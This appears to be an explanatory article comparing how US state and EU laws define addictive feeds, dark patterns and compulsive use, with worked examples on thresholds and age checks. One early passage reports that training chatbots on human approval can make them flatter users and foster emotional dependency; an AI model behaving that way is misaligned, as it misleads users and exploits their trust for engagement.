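# How laws define addictive design and manipulative interfaces, and what the definitions mean for AI companions and assistants

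## What the laws are trying to separate

Consumer-protection and child-safety laws target addictive design and manipulative interfaces, two categories that overlap. Addictive design, according to its critics, causes compulsive or excessive use of a digital product. A manipulative interface steers people into choices they would not otherwise have made. Legislators in the United States and the European Union have been trying to define both since the late 2010s. This is hard because people spend a lot of time with products they like and with products they struggle to leave, so a law that only counted hours or visits would cover both kinds of product.

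A traveller might open a translation app twenty times a day, getting a phrase each time and closing it again. A short-video app starts a new clip whenever one ends, has no last page, and sends a notification an hour after the traveller has put the phone away. It also counts consecutive days of use as a "streak", which resets to zero after a missed day. The translation app may look like the stronger habit if only visits are counted. The European Parliament's resolution of December 2023, *Addictive design of online services and consumer protection* (2023), draws much the same contrast. It mentions traffic, banking and translation apps as tools that solve specific problems, and criticises designs that remove "stopping cues", the moments at which a person would naturally finish. The Parliament also conceded that many services seek both a good experience for users and a captive audience.

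### How a product comes to hold attention

Much of a feed's pull comes from ranking. A recommender system is the software that decides which post, video or product a person sees next. Large social platforms commonly rank by predicted engagement, that is, by how much use an item is likely to produce. The system first gathers a pool of candidate items. A model trained on past behaviour then estimates, for each item, how likely this particular user is to like it, comment on it or keep watching. The system multiplies each estimate by a weight that the company has set, adds the results and sorts the items by the total:

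score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × expected minutes watched

Suppose a feed ranks videos by a score that gives a like a weight of 1, a minute of viewing 0.5, and comments 0. A cooking lesson with a 30% chance of a like and two expected minutes of viewing scores 1.3. A video of strangers arguing, with a 10% chance of a like and four expected minutes, scores 2.1, so it appears first. The score doesn't account for whether the viewer will be glad an hour later to have watched it.

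A company could add one, for instance from a survey or a "not interested" button. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors advise platforms to prioritise children's explicit signals over their behaviour, according to *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke. But platforms have a commercial incentive to do the opposite. *Addictive design on online platforms* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026) describes a social media business model that depends on keeping users online as long as possible to show them more advertising.

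A chatbot can keep people talking even though it has no feed to rank and its developer may not want to maximise the time they spend on it. Developers commonly train language models on human approval. Raters choose the better of two replies, or users press a thumbs-up, and a second model learns to predict those judgments. The developer then adjusts the chatbot until its replies score well with the second model. If people tend to approve of replies that agree with them or sound concerned for them, training makes the chatbot agree and express concern more, including in conversations that nobody rated. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, notes that a bot can feel like a friend without calling itself one, and that such behaviour can arise from training.

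Some makers of AI companions, chatbots built or marketed for an ongoing personal relationship, may add features beyond the chatbot's warmth that are deliberately designed to keep users coming back. But where the warmth is a by-product, a regulator may not find a decision to make the product hard to stop using, or even one comparable to choosing the weights that rank posts in a feed.

### Engaging, addictive, manipulative, deceptive

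Both the debate and the statutes mix up the terms "engaging", "addictive", "manipulative" and "deceptive". A product is engaging if people use it a lot, which is not in itself good or bad. "Addictive" adds the claim that people have trouble controlling their use, so they keep coming back or stay on despite having meant to stop. Some drafters prefer "compulsive use", which avoids the medical word and roughly means repeated use that a person finds hard to control. A manipulative design influences a decision through pressure, obstruction or exploiting a weakness, and the decision may have nothing to do with time spent. "Deceptive" is the narrowest term because it requires a false or misleading impression.

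A design can be deceptive, manipulative or addictive without being all three. A fake countdown clock at a checkout deceives shoppers but doesn't draw them back. A cancellation process with six screens and a tiny exit link can be manipulative even if every word in it is true. Infinite scroll makes no false statement and pushes no particular purchase, but it appears on almost every list of addictive features.

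Older rules fit that last case badly. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, already prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. The European Parliament objected that such rules cover influence on choices but leave out behavioural design that is "addictive per se". DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on that law, argues that these designs wear users down over time, so rules about individual decisions cannot deal with them adequately. A person who watches forty clips makes forty small decisions, and perhaps none is distorted enough on its own to break those rules.

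Others think the category itself is a mistake. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank, argues that "addictive design" conflates addiction with attention and engagement, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could as easily cover books and television. The objection has some force even against careful wording. In its 2025 consultation, the European Commission described addictive features as those "that make consumers spend more time and money online than intended". A good detective novel also keeps people up later than they intended. The Commission's wording is better than a plain count of hours because it uses the user's own plans as the baseline, but it would need to add a criterion about method or harm to cover the video app without also covering the novel.

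### Where the terms came from

The two vocabularies have separate histories. Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer, coined "dark patterns" in 2010. Deceptive Patterns' *Dr Harry Brignull* says the term originally meant the "manipulative, deceptive and coercive design techniques" that trick people online, so it combined several ideas from the start. Brignull's website opened that August as a library for what List Apart's *Dark Patterns* calls "naming and shaming deceptive user interfaces". A typical entry describes costs that stay hidden until checkout.

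The term "dark patterns" has since spread widely. Michael McGrath, the EU's consumer-protection commissioner, has cited data showing that 97% of popular platforms use them (Kitson, 2026, *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*). A figure that high suggests that the practice is very common, that the term is very broad, or both.

"Addictive" design came into legislation by another route. In July 2019 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced the SMART Act. The U.S. Senate's *Social Media Addiction Reduction Technology Act* (2019) opens by targeting practices that exploit psychology or brain physiology "to substantially impede freedom of choice". This wording describes manipulation, although the bill is named after addiction. According to LegiScan's *SMART Act Social Media Addiction Reduction Technology Act* (2019), the bill would have banned infinite scroll,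 auto refill and autoplay, and set a default limit of 30 minutes a day across all of a user's devices. It went to committee and never became law.

The turning point in Europe was a non-binding resolution that the European Parliament passed on 12 December 2023 by 545 votes to 12, with 61 abstentions. According to the Parliament's *New EU rules needed to address digital addiction*, members wanted harmful techniques that existing consumer law did not cover, such as infinite scroll and default autoplay, to be assessed and banned. They threatened to use the Parliament's own right of initiative if the Commission did not act.

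The Commission took nearly three years to act. It proposed the KIDS Act, a child-safety regulation, on 17 September 2026 and the Digital Fairness Act, a rewrite of consumer law, on 11 November. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) cites the 2023 resolution among the calls it responds to. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) observe in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

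In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the DSA. Negreiro and Anaç point out that the DSA never uses the term "addictive design". The Commission relied instead on the duty of very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to minors and to users' well-being.

### The parts of a legal definition

Any rule of this kind must define who has to obey it, what triggers it, what it exempts, and what happens to a product that falls under it. Much of the argument is about what triggers the rule, but the other three elements can decide a case just as easily.

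Coverage can be narrow. The DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces binds only online platforms, which leaves out many games. The corresponding article of the Digital Fairness Act would bind every trader with an online interface (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Small firms are also exempt from some duties, and the DSA's ban does not apply where consumer or data-protection law already does. Under the KIDS Act, a provider can avoid the design duties for a user by establishing that the user is over 18, according to *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026). It would do so through age assurance, which means any method of establishing whether a user is a minor, from document checks to age estimation.

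The trigger is the fact that a regulator has to prove. It may be:

- an input, such as personal data that the platform uses to choose what comes next;
- a feature, such as infinite scroll;
- an intention, such as a plan to raise time spent;
- an effect on behaviour, such as a decision the user would not otherwise have taken;
- a harm, such as injury to health or a financial loss.

Items further down that list tend to be harder to prove. Anyone with a phone can check for a feature, but proving harm requires evidence about how people are affected. Legislators therefore combine triggers. Article 9 of the KIDS Act would forbid social media and video-sharing platforms to use design "intended or likely" to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors, so a regulator could succeed by proving either intent or likely effect.

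*Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (Busch, Fletcher and Ledger, 2026) proposes a stricter test with three conditions that must all be met. The feature must be persuasive, aim predominantly at engagement, and create a risk of overuse or compulsive habits. The test is meant to preserve the benefits of such features for people who use them responsibly. A chatbot whose warmth is a by-product of training might fall outside the definition because it fails the second condition. Apple, Snapchat and TikTok were among the companies that gave the project support or input, though the report disclaims any responsibility on their part.

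The legal consequences range from warnings to outright bans. Between these are consent rules and default-off rules, under which a feature stays off until the user or a parent turns it on. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that the Act would blacklist dark patterns and provide an off switch for addictive features. An off switch relies on users to stop, although the theory behind the law is that they have trouble stopping. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, writing from the campaign group European Digital Rights, criticises the proposal for leaving too much responsibility with users. The Commission seems to have shared this worry when it took the preliminary view that TikTok needed to change its basic design.

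### One feature, five triggers

Autoplay, the function that starts the next video without a tap, shows how much depends on the choice of trigger.

New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976 both regulate the "addictive feed", which they define by an input, data about the user. The term broadly means a feed of user-made or user-shared media that a platform selects or ranks with that data. Under this type of rule, whether autoplay is covered depends only on what plays next. The rule covers a clip that the platform picked using the viewer's history. It doesn't cover the next lecture in a series that the viewer chose, or the next episode of a studio drama on a streaming service (because no user made or shared it), even though either could take up just as much of the viewer's time.

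If a law lists prohibited features and autoplay is one of them, the ban covers lectures as well as clips unless the legislature writes an exception, and nobody has to prove that anyone watched longer. If the law instead depends on the company's intent, the evidence is in the company's files. Such a law would prohibit autoplay introduced to raise viewing time but allow identical autoplay introduced to help people who cannot easily tap a screen.

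The reach of an effect trigger depends on which effects the law counts. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the consumer law now in force, requires an influence on a "transactional decision". Osborne Clarke concluded in 2025 that the directive only partially covers addictive design, since urging people to stay online longer than they intended does not directly count as such an influence. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that Article 3(3) of the Act would make continuing to use a service a transactional decision, a reading that the paper says had already emerged under the directive. This definition would let regulators challenge autoplay on any consumer service, even though it doesn't mention autoplay, but they would still have to show that autoplay distorted the decision to keep watching.

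The EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative or exploitative techniques in AI systems only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The law firm Osborne Clarke calls that threshold high. Ordinary autoplay seems unlikely to meet it.

### The main laws and proposals in December 2026

The table adds two kinds of American law to those already mentioned. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer regulator, applies general bans on deceptive and unfair practices. These bans long predate both vocabularies. New York and California have passed laws specifically about companion chatbots.

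| Law or proposal | Trigger | Whom it protects | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 (US) | Deception; or substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh | All consumers | In force |
| SAFE for Kids Act (New York) | Input: user data behind a feed of user-made or user-shared media | Minors | Enacted 2024; duties start 180 days after the attorney general's final rules |
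| SB 976 (California) | Input, as in New York | Minors | Enacted 2024; industry challenge in federal court; statutory start of age assurance January 2027 |
| Companion chatbot laws (New York, California) | Capability: the chatbot can sustain a human-like relationship | All users, with extra duties towards minors in California | In force since November 2025 and January 2026 |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (EU) | Effect on a transactional decision | All consumers | In force; the Digital Fairness Act would replace it |
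| Digital Services Act (EU) | Deceptive or manipulative interface; risks to minors and well-being | Platform users, with special duties towards minors | In force |
| AI Act, Article 5 (EU) | Manipulation or exploitation, with material distortion of behaviour and significant harm | Everyone, with a separate ban on exploiting vulnerable groups | Prohibitions in force since February 2025 |
| KIDS Act (EU) | Design intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use; for chatbots, simulated relationships likely to create emotional dependency | Minors | Proposal of September 2026 |
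| Digital Fairness Act (EU) | Deceptive, manipulative or distorting interface; features that lead to compulsive or excessive use | All consumers | Proposal of November 2026 |

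## Feeds defined by the data they use: New York and California

New York and California regulate "addictive feeds" without requiring proof that anyone is addicted. New York enacted the Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act in June 2024, and California enacted SB 976 three months later. Both laws generally require a platform to establish that a user is an adult, or get a parent's consent, before showing that user a feed of posts chosen using data about them.

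### New York's definition, clause by clause

The definition in the New York State Senate's *Section 1500 Definitions* covers a website or app, or any portion of one, that shows a user "multiple pieces of media generated or shared by users" and recommends, selects or prioritises them using information associated with the user or the user's device.

"Media" means text, images or video. The definition covers media that users share as well as media they make, so a newspaper article or a clip from a studio film counts once a user posts it. The pieces may appear "concurrently or sequentially", which covers both a page of thumbnails and an app that shows one clip at a time. The words "or a portion thereof" mean that a single tab can be an addictive feed even if the rest of the app is not.

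A feed that uses only a small amount of personal data still meets the definition, which covers feeds that rely on such data "in whole or in part". For example, a platform that ranked posts almost entirely by general popularity, with a slight adjustment for each user's history, would have an addictive feed.

The definition first covers any information associated with the user or device, then exempts information that is neither persistently associated with the user or device nor about the user's past interactions with other people's media. The attorney general's final rules of 28 July 2026 state the test positively, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. A feed qualifies if the platform ranks it using information persistently associated with the user or device, or using the user's past interactions with user-made content, including interactions on other platforms.

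Suppose someone without an account opens a video site. The feed is exempt if the site uses their rough location to pick local clips and then discards the location. But the feed seems to be covered if the site picks a football clip because they have just watched three others, even if it deletes the record a minute later.

The statute has eight exclusions in all, and most of them protect an ordinary function that the broad opening words would otherwise catch.

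| What the platform shows or relies on | What the exclusion saves |
|---|---|
| Information not persistently tied to the user or device and not about past interactions | Local clips picked from a visitor's rough location |
| Privacy or accessibility settings the user chose, and technical information about the device | Captioned videos for a deaf user; formats that suit an old phone |
| Specific media the user expressly requested, or posts from authors, pages and groups the user subscribes to | A feed of followed accounts in time order |
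| The user's express request to block, promote or demote such media | Mute buttons and lists of favourite accounts |
| Direct and private communications | An inbox, even one that puts close friends at the top |
| Media shown only in response to a specific search | Search results |
| The next item in an existing sequence from the same source | Part two of a three-part repair guide |
| Whatever the Act itself makes necessary | Changing a feed because the user is a minor |

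The exclusions for requested media apply only if the platform does not also rank that media using other information about the user. A tab that shows followed accounts in time order is therefore exempt, but it would lose the exemption if it put first the friends whose photos the user looks at longest. The search exclusion covers media that the platform selects "only" in response to the query, so it would appear not to cover results that the platform reorders based on the user's past clicks.

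### When a feed is a "significant part" of an app

The Act applies to a company only if an addictive feed is a significant part of its service, which the final rules define as 20% over a six-month period.

Lawyers describe this threshold in different ways. Crowell & Moring's *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026) puts it at 20% of "user traffic interactions", and Lowenstein Sandler's *Meta's Historic Settlement With State Attorneys General* at 20% of user engagement. Inside Privacy and ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) both put it at 20% of the time that monthly active users spend on the platform. The state's own announcement, reproduced in News Photos Features' *NYS Governor Hochul, AG James Announce Safe for Kids Act Rules*, also uses time. Time is the most reliable reading because the announcement comes from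 the office that wrote the rules.

The choice can decide a case. Take an app that 10 million people use every month, mostly for messaging, with a tab of short videos that it ranks by each person's viewing history. Over six months the average user spends 38 hours on messages and 12 on the videos:

share of time = 12 ÷ (38 + 12) = 24%

The Act therefore applies. Suppose the rules counted interactions instead. If people send 50 messages an hour, they send 1,900. If they like or comment on videos 25 times an hour, they do so 300 times. The video tab then accounts for 300 of 2,200 interactions, or about 14%, and the Act would not apply. But if each clip watched also counts as an interaction, at two clips a minute, the tab's share rises to 48%. A threshold based on interactions would need a further definition of "interaction."

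Measuring by time also has a weakness, because the threshold combines all users' hours. Suppose 500,000 of the app's users each spend 100 hours on the videos and 20 on messages, while the other 9.5 million each spend 2 hours on the videos and 38 on messages. The videos then take up 69 million of 440 million hours, or about 16%. That is below the threshold, so the Act doesn't apply, and the app may show its ranked videos to minors in the heavy group, even though that group spends five-sixths of its time on them.

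A company near the threshold can also change the feed's share of time without making the videos any less absorbing, because the threshold measures how central the feed is to the app, not how strongly it holds viewers. In the original example, raising messaging from 38 hours to 50 would bring the videos down to 19%. Moving the videos into a separate app would have the opposite effect, since nearly all the time in the new app would be spent on the feed.

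The technology trade association NetChoice objects in *New York's Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime* that no platform can measure the figure in advance, which it argues leaves the attorney general free to decide afterwards who broke the law. Platforms can't measure future use, but they can measure how long people spend on each tab, as ZwillGen advises companies to do. The objection matters mostly for an app whose share is close to 20%, because the rules look at any six-month period and a popular new feature could push the app above that threshold.

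According to Lowenstein Sandler, a platform is exempt if it has fewer than 5 million monthly active users or fewer than 20,000 users who are minors, unless it is aimed mainly at minors.

### What New York requires of a covered platform

New York's ban applies by default to feeds for everyone in the state, including adults. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1501*, a covered platform may not provide an addictive feed to a user unless it has used reasonable methods to determine that the user is not a minor, or has obtained verifiable parental consent. An adult who wants to keep a personalised feed must therefore go through age assurance or have already given the platform enough information to infer their age.

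The platform must still let minors use the service with a different feed, such as posts from accounts they follow in chronological order. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1504* (Public.Law) also bars it from charging them more or giving them a worse service, except where compliance makes that necessary. The Act therefore keeps addictive feeds off by default for minors unless a parent allows them.

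Before the platform can seek a parent's consent, the minor must ask for the feature, the platform must explain that the law requires a parent's agreement, and the minor must agree to the platform contacting a parent. The parent must also go through age assurance. Either the minor or the parent can withdraw consent later. ZwillGen adds that the notice to the parent must explain that the child can use the service without the addictive feed. A teenager who doesn't want a parent to know about an account can therefore refuse the contact and keep the account without the personalised feed.

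A platform also needs parental consent to send minors notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. This part of the Act applies regardless of what data the platform used to compose the notification.

ZwillGen describes three kinds of age assurance in the rules. Age estimation analyses a characteristic such as a face in a selfie or a voice in a recording. Age inference draws on other verified information, such as the history of an email address. Age verification uses identity documents or official records. Platforms can choose among them but must offer at least one method that does not require government-issued ID.

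The rules limit how often a method may mistake a minor for an adult, and the limits loosen as users approach 18. A method may mistake at most 1% of children aged 8 to 13 and 15% of 17-year-olds for adults. Allowing more errors for older minors is sensible, since it is hard to tell from a face or browsing history whether someone is almost 18 or has just turned 18.

An accredited third party must test and certify each method every year. Test results must be kept for at least five years according to the state's announcement, but for ten according to ZwillGen and Crowell & Moring. Inside Privacy reports both periods, with ten years for test results and certifications and five for records of individual age checks, such as the date and the method used.

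The attorney general's office is the only enforcer named in the state's account of enforcement. It can sue to stop violations and seek up to $5,000 for each one. The total could vary widely depending on how a court counts violations. If each minor who received an unlawful feed counted as a separate violation, a company that served such feeds to 10,000 minors could face up to $50 million in penalties.

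### California's version

California's SB 976 uses nearly the same definition as New York's law, so a company that had rebuilt its feed for New York would already have made most of the changes California requires. The differences in Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 27000.5* still matter in borderline cases.

California includes audio in its list of media, so a feed of users' voice recordings can count as addictive. It also covers information "provided by the user" as well as information otherwise associated with the user or device, so a feed built from a questionnaire is clearly included. Like New York, California exempts private messages between users, privacy and accessibility settings, search terms that the platform doesn't keep tied to the user, and information that isn't persistent and doesn't concern past interactions. It adds an exemption for device signals about whether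 the user is a minor.

The largest difference between the two laws concerns autoplay. Both states exempt media that the user expressly requested and the next item in an existing sequence, but California withdraws these exemptions if audio or video plays automatically. If a student picks a series of lectures that another user uploaded, the next lecture can play automatically in New York without the series losing its exemption, whereas in California the series stays exempt only if the student has to press play. California's rule therefore depends on more than data, since the platform could use exactly the same information whether or not the next lecture plays automatically.

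California also exempts services on which users interact only through commercial transactions or consumer reviews, and feeds whose primary purpose is cloud storage. Without the exemption for commerce, a second-hand marketplace that ranked sellers' photographs by a buyer's browsing history could fit the definition. New York's statutory definition has no equivalent exemptions, and Crowell & Moring warn that the Act could extend to apps, games and streaming services.

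Both states require the feed to be a significant part of the service, but California gives no percentage. The California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons* explains that the state's proposed rules of 15 May 2026 adopt the statute's definition unchanged. New York's law clearly covers the messaging app whose users spend 24% of their time on videos and clearly excludes the version with 16%, but under California's law a company would have to guess about both.

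SB 976 restricts notifications during certain night-time hours and also during school hours, which New York's law does not cover. Platforms must also give parents controls. According to the California Department of Justice's description of the bill, these include a daily limit on a child's access to addictive feeds, set to one hour by default, and a way to hide likes and other engagement counts. The daily limit is closer to what most people probably expect from a law on addictive design, because it concerns how long a child uses the product.

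The duty to check ages begins on 1 January 2027, later than the rest of the law. Until then, an operator breaks the rules on feeds and notifications only if it actually knows that the user is a minor. From that date, the operator must know or reasonably determine that the user is not a minor, or get a parent's consent, according to the California Department of Justice's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). NetChoice is challenging the law in federal court, though an appeals court let most of it take effect in September 2025.

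The state's proposed rules largely let platforms choose how to check users' ages, but a platform can't rely on users declaring that they are adults, on terms of service that exclude minors, or on a payment method that minors can also use. If it scans faces, it must take steps against people holding up a photograph or playing a recorded video. If the data it uses for marketing suggests that a user is 15, it must take that into account. It can't offer government identification as the only method, and it must give users a way to appeal.

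In California, a platform can't show a user the feed if the age check is inconclusive. Under New York's statute, a platform that has used compliant methods and has not determined that the user is a minor presumes the user is an adult unless it learns otherwise. But according to New York's announcement of its final rules, companies must determine that a user is an adult before showing the feed, so the presumption may help platforms less than its wording suggests.

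From 1 January 2027, a separate California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, will require operating system providers to send apps a signal of the user's age bracket. Under the proposed rules, a platform could rely on a signal that the user is an adult instead of doing its own check, unless it has clear and convincing information to the contrary. California would also require platforms to publish a report on their methods, including figures on how well they identify minors, whereas New York requires outside certification and sets maximum error rates.

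Those rules were not yet final in late November 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* page lists them as under review following public comments, and the state's Office of Administrative Law has yet to check them. The statute's deadline for adopting them is the day the new duty begins.

### Why the laws don't require proof of addiction

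The legislatures judged the harm of a whole class of feeds, so the attorneys general don't have to do so in each case. California's lawmakers cited reports that more than a third of 12- to 17-year-olds use social media almost constantly. They also cited links between social media use and depressive symptoms, poor sleep and disordered eating. These findings give a reason to regulate the platforms, but they concern social media use in general and don't establish how much of the harm comes from personalized ranking.

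New York's case for singling out ranking is that platforms gather data about a user and use it to encourage that user to stay and come back. Without the user's history, a platform can't tailor the estimates in the ranking formula described earlier, so the feed should be somewhat less effective at keeping that person engaged.

Data use is also much easier to prove than compulsion. A company's engineers know which inputs their ranking system takes, so its lawyers can check the design against the statute before launch, and an investigator can check it from code and internal documents. If a law depended on compulsive use, the parties would have to argue about what compulsion is, how many users have it, and whether the feed or something else in their lives caused it. The product might well have changed by the time the evidence was good enough.

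The data rule also makes it clear how to comply. A company that switches a minor to a chronological feed knows it has met this part of its obligations, but under a duty not to encourage "excessive use", engineers have no obvious way to tell when they have changed the product enough.

CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, complains that California's proposed rules leave terms such as "addictive" inadequately defined. This is only partly convincing as a complaint about legal certainty, because SB 976 defines an addictive feed in some detail, and a company can follow most of that definition without taking a view on what addiction is. The unspecified term "significant part" is a more serious gap. CCIA is more convincing when it questions the scientific support for the terms, because the definition contains no measure of addiction. The statute would have the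 same legal effect if it called the same thing a "personalised user-content feed".

### What the definition catches and what it misses

A recipe-sharing app might have 8 million monthly users, many of them teenagers, and rank other people's recipes based on the recipes each user has saved. A typical user chooses something within four minutes and closes the app. Because users spend most of their time in the app on that ranked list, New York's Act applies, and SB 976 very likely does too. Neither law requires proof that any teenager struggled to stop looking at recipes, and the company can't defend itself by showing that none did.

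The consequences are fairly mild for the teenagers, who can still search for recipes, follow cooks they like and get a parent's permission for the ranked list. But the app can't easily replace the list with one that respects their stated wishes. New York's exclusions cover requests for specific media, authors, pages and groups, but don't mention topics. A user could join a vegetarian group and see its posts, but if the user ticks "vegetarian" on a form and the app keeps that preference to rank recipes, the law seems to apply to the feed, just as it would if the app had inferred the preference from hundreds of clicks. Treating the two alike is awkward, because a preference people deliberately state is a better guide to what they want than a record of what held their attention.

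Age checks also affect adults. NetChoice argues that every user must hand over sensitive information so that platforms can screen out minors, and that platforms must then store it. The New York statute reduces this risk by requiring platforms to delete information they collect for an age check immediately after the attempt, with exceptions for legal compliance, and by forbidding other uses. But the rules also require platforms to keep a record of each check, and a breach can happen before deletion. The risk seems to outweigh the benefit for the recipe app, but it is easier to justify for a platform where children spend hours a day on ranked clips.

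The omissions are harder to justify. A platform could keep endless scrolling, autoplay and streaks and show every user the same videos, ranked by how long the average viewer watches. The video of strangers arguing could still outrank the cooking lesson. New York's definition would not cover this feed, because the platform uses no information about the person watching. The feed would probably be less absorbing than a tailored one, but a company could still optimise every other part of it to keep children watching.

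Other products fall outside these definitions because users did not make the media. A puzzle game that takes away a player's progress after a missed day has no user-made posts to rank, and a streaming service can personalise recommendations of its own dramas to any degree. The definitions also seem to exclude videos that a platform generates with its own AI system and selects for each viewer, and perhaps a companion chatbot's replies, however much the bot remembers about the user.

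A New York bill from the 2025–2026 session uses a broader definition. In the text that LegiPlex carries, an addictive feed is "a regularly updated stream of algorithmic recommendations", whether or not the platform uses personal data. This would cover a feed that is the same for everyone. It would also cover a newspaper's automatically updated list of its most-read articles, at least if "algorithmic recommendations" has its ordinary meaning, but the bill would affect the newspaper only if such lists were a significant part of its service.

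A separate New York law on warning labels, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, keeps the definition of an addictive feed but also covers other features. The New York State Senate's text defines an "addictive feature" as an addictive feed, autoplay or infinite scroll. A social media platform that offers any of these as a significant part of its service must display a warning about excessive use and mental health, using the wording in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1521*. The platform that shows everyone the same endless videos would therefore have to carry the label, though it could still show those videos to children without asking their parents.

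## Lists of features and the compulsive-use test in US child-safety laws

A legislature can regulate features such as endless scrolling and streaks, regardless of what data a company uses, by naming them in a statute or by prohibiting any design that leads to compulsive use. The second approach leaves companies to work out which of their features lead to compulsive use. Nebraska's Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act takes the first approach, and Vermont's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act takes the second. Both laws passed in May 2025 and protect users under 18. Sanchez (2025), in *Comparison of Nebraska Age-Appropriate Design Code & Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code*, finds them "very different in substance", partly because each state tried in its own way to avoid the free-speech problems that had stopped California's earlier code.

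### Nebraska's list

Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 504* (2025) regulates the "covered design feature", which means any part of a service that will lead people to use it more, measured by "frequency, time spent, or activity". The act names five examples. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and fifteen days later its sponsor introduced a replacement list in Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1119* (2026). The governor signed the new list into law in April as part of a larger bill, and it has applied since 17 July, according to LexBlog.

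| List from January 2026 | List from July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Infinite scroll | Infinite scroll, except for content the user requested or searched for |
| Rewards for frequent visits or time spent | Gamification, such as streaks, badges and rewards |
| Notifications | The clustering, timing or volume of notifications |
| In-game purchases | Virtual currencies and purchases of digital items |
| Appearance-altering filters | Filters and other features that give a false perception of an image |
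| Not listed | Autoplay |
| Not listed | Visible counts of likes, comments and views |
| Not listed | Requiring an account, or repeatedly prompting for one, to see public posts |
| Not listed | Disappearing content that prompts urgent use |
| Not listed | Barriers to deleting an account or removing connections |
| Not listed | Features that raise use through the illusion of talking with a human and seek to elicit intimacy |

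The new list mixes addictive design with manipulation, since barriers to deleting an account work by obstruction rather than habit.

Listed features are still legal, but a covered company must give minors a tool to opt out of those that are "unnecessary in order to provide" the service. The tool must start at its most protective setting, which comes close to turning these features off by default, though minors can apparently turn them back on without a parent's consent. Parents get separate tools to change a child's settings and limit time. The act bans some practices outright, including dark patterns aimed at minors and notifications between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. or during school hours. The attorney general can seek up to $50,000 for each violation.

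Nebraska's attorney general generally doesn't have to prove that a company wanted a feature to be habit-forming, or knew that it was. The act's knowledge requirement applies to the user's age. The act counts inferences as knowledge, and if the marketing department has classed someone as a minor, the company can't rely on that person's claim to be 19. Sanchez points out that marketing categories can be as broad as "Gen Z", which includes children and adults, so a company could have trouble telling whether it legally knows that a user is a minor.

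The definition also leaves unclear whether its list is complete. The word "includes" normally introduces examples, so the general words about encouraging activity would cover features that aren't listed. But the bill as introduced in the Nebraska Legislature read "includes, but is not limited to", and the enacted version omits "but is not limited to". A company could argue that legislators meant to close the list. If they did not, the definition is very broad, because a faster search function or a better video also encourages activity. When CCIA asked the governor to veto the 2026 changes, it complained that services would struggle to determine their responsibilities. That is a fair criticism of the general words, but much less so of a specific term like "infinite scroll".

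At first, the list of features may have mattered less than which companies the act covered. The original act applied only to companies that earned at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data, and Sanchez thought this could exclude many subscription and advertising-supported platforms. The amended act covers companies that earn most of their revenue online and either take in more than $25 million a year or process the data of at least 50,000 consumers, households or devices.

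### Vermont's test of compulsive use

The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to an age-appropriate design code* (2025) defines compulsive use as repetitive use that "materially disrupts one or more major life activities of a minor", such as sleeping, eating, learning or concentrating. The definition sets no minimum number of hours. It might cover a teenager who watches clips for forty minutes at 3 a.m. every school night, but probably not one who watches all Saturday afternoon and still sleeps, eats and studies normally.

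Nebraska's original bill contained a similar test. It defined compulsive usage as "persistent and repetitive" use that "substantially limits" a major life activity, and it required companies to take reasonable care to prevent it. The enacted law omits both the definition and the duty. "Substantially limits" comes from American disability law, so courts would have had precedents to consult. Vermont's definition uses "materially disrupts", which doesn't come with those precedents, and it doesn't require the use to be persistent. ZwillGen suggests that Vermont's standard could be interpreted more broadly than those in other states' design codes.

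Under Vermont's duty of care, a company that processes a minor's data must ensure that its design "will not result in" reasonably foreseeable compulsive use. The state would have to show only that this result was reasonably foreseeable, not that the company intended or predicted it. Fox Rothschild's *The Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* (2025) calls the duty vague because it is "result based". A company that foresaw a risk of compulsive use and took every sensible precaution could apparently still be in breach if it failed to prevent it. Nebraska's abandoned duty of reasonable care would have given that company a defence.

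A third option is to define features by the company's purpose. Colorado's draft privacy rules covered features that companies develop "in order to significantly increase" use. CCIA objected in 2025 that this treated companies trying to design better products the same as companies using deception. The objection is reasonable, since most product teams want people to use their products more. Vermont avoids this problem by requiring that use disrupt the user's life, but disruption is much harder to prove than a plan to increase use.

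Vermont also tries to separate design from content. The content a minor viewed cannot establish compulsive use, so the state would have to attribute the disruption to a feature such as autoplay rather than to the appeal of the videos. In practice, design and content work together, because autoplay is unlikely to keep people watching videos that bore them.

Vermont also regulates personalised feeds, and its rule solves a problem that New York's law leaves open. The rule generally forbids companies to select media using a minor's personal data, but it allows them to follow an express request for a category (one of its examples is "cat videos"). The recipe app described earlier could therefore rank recipes for a teenager who had asked for vegetarian ones.

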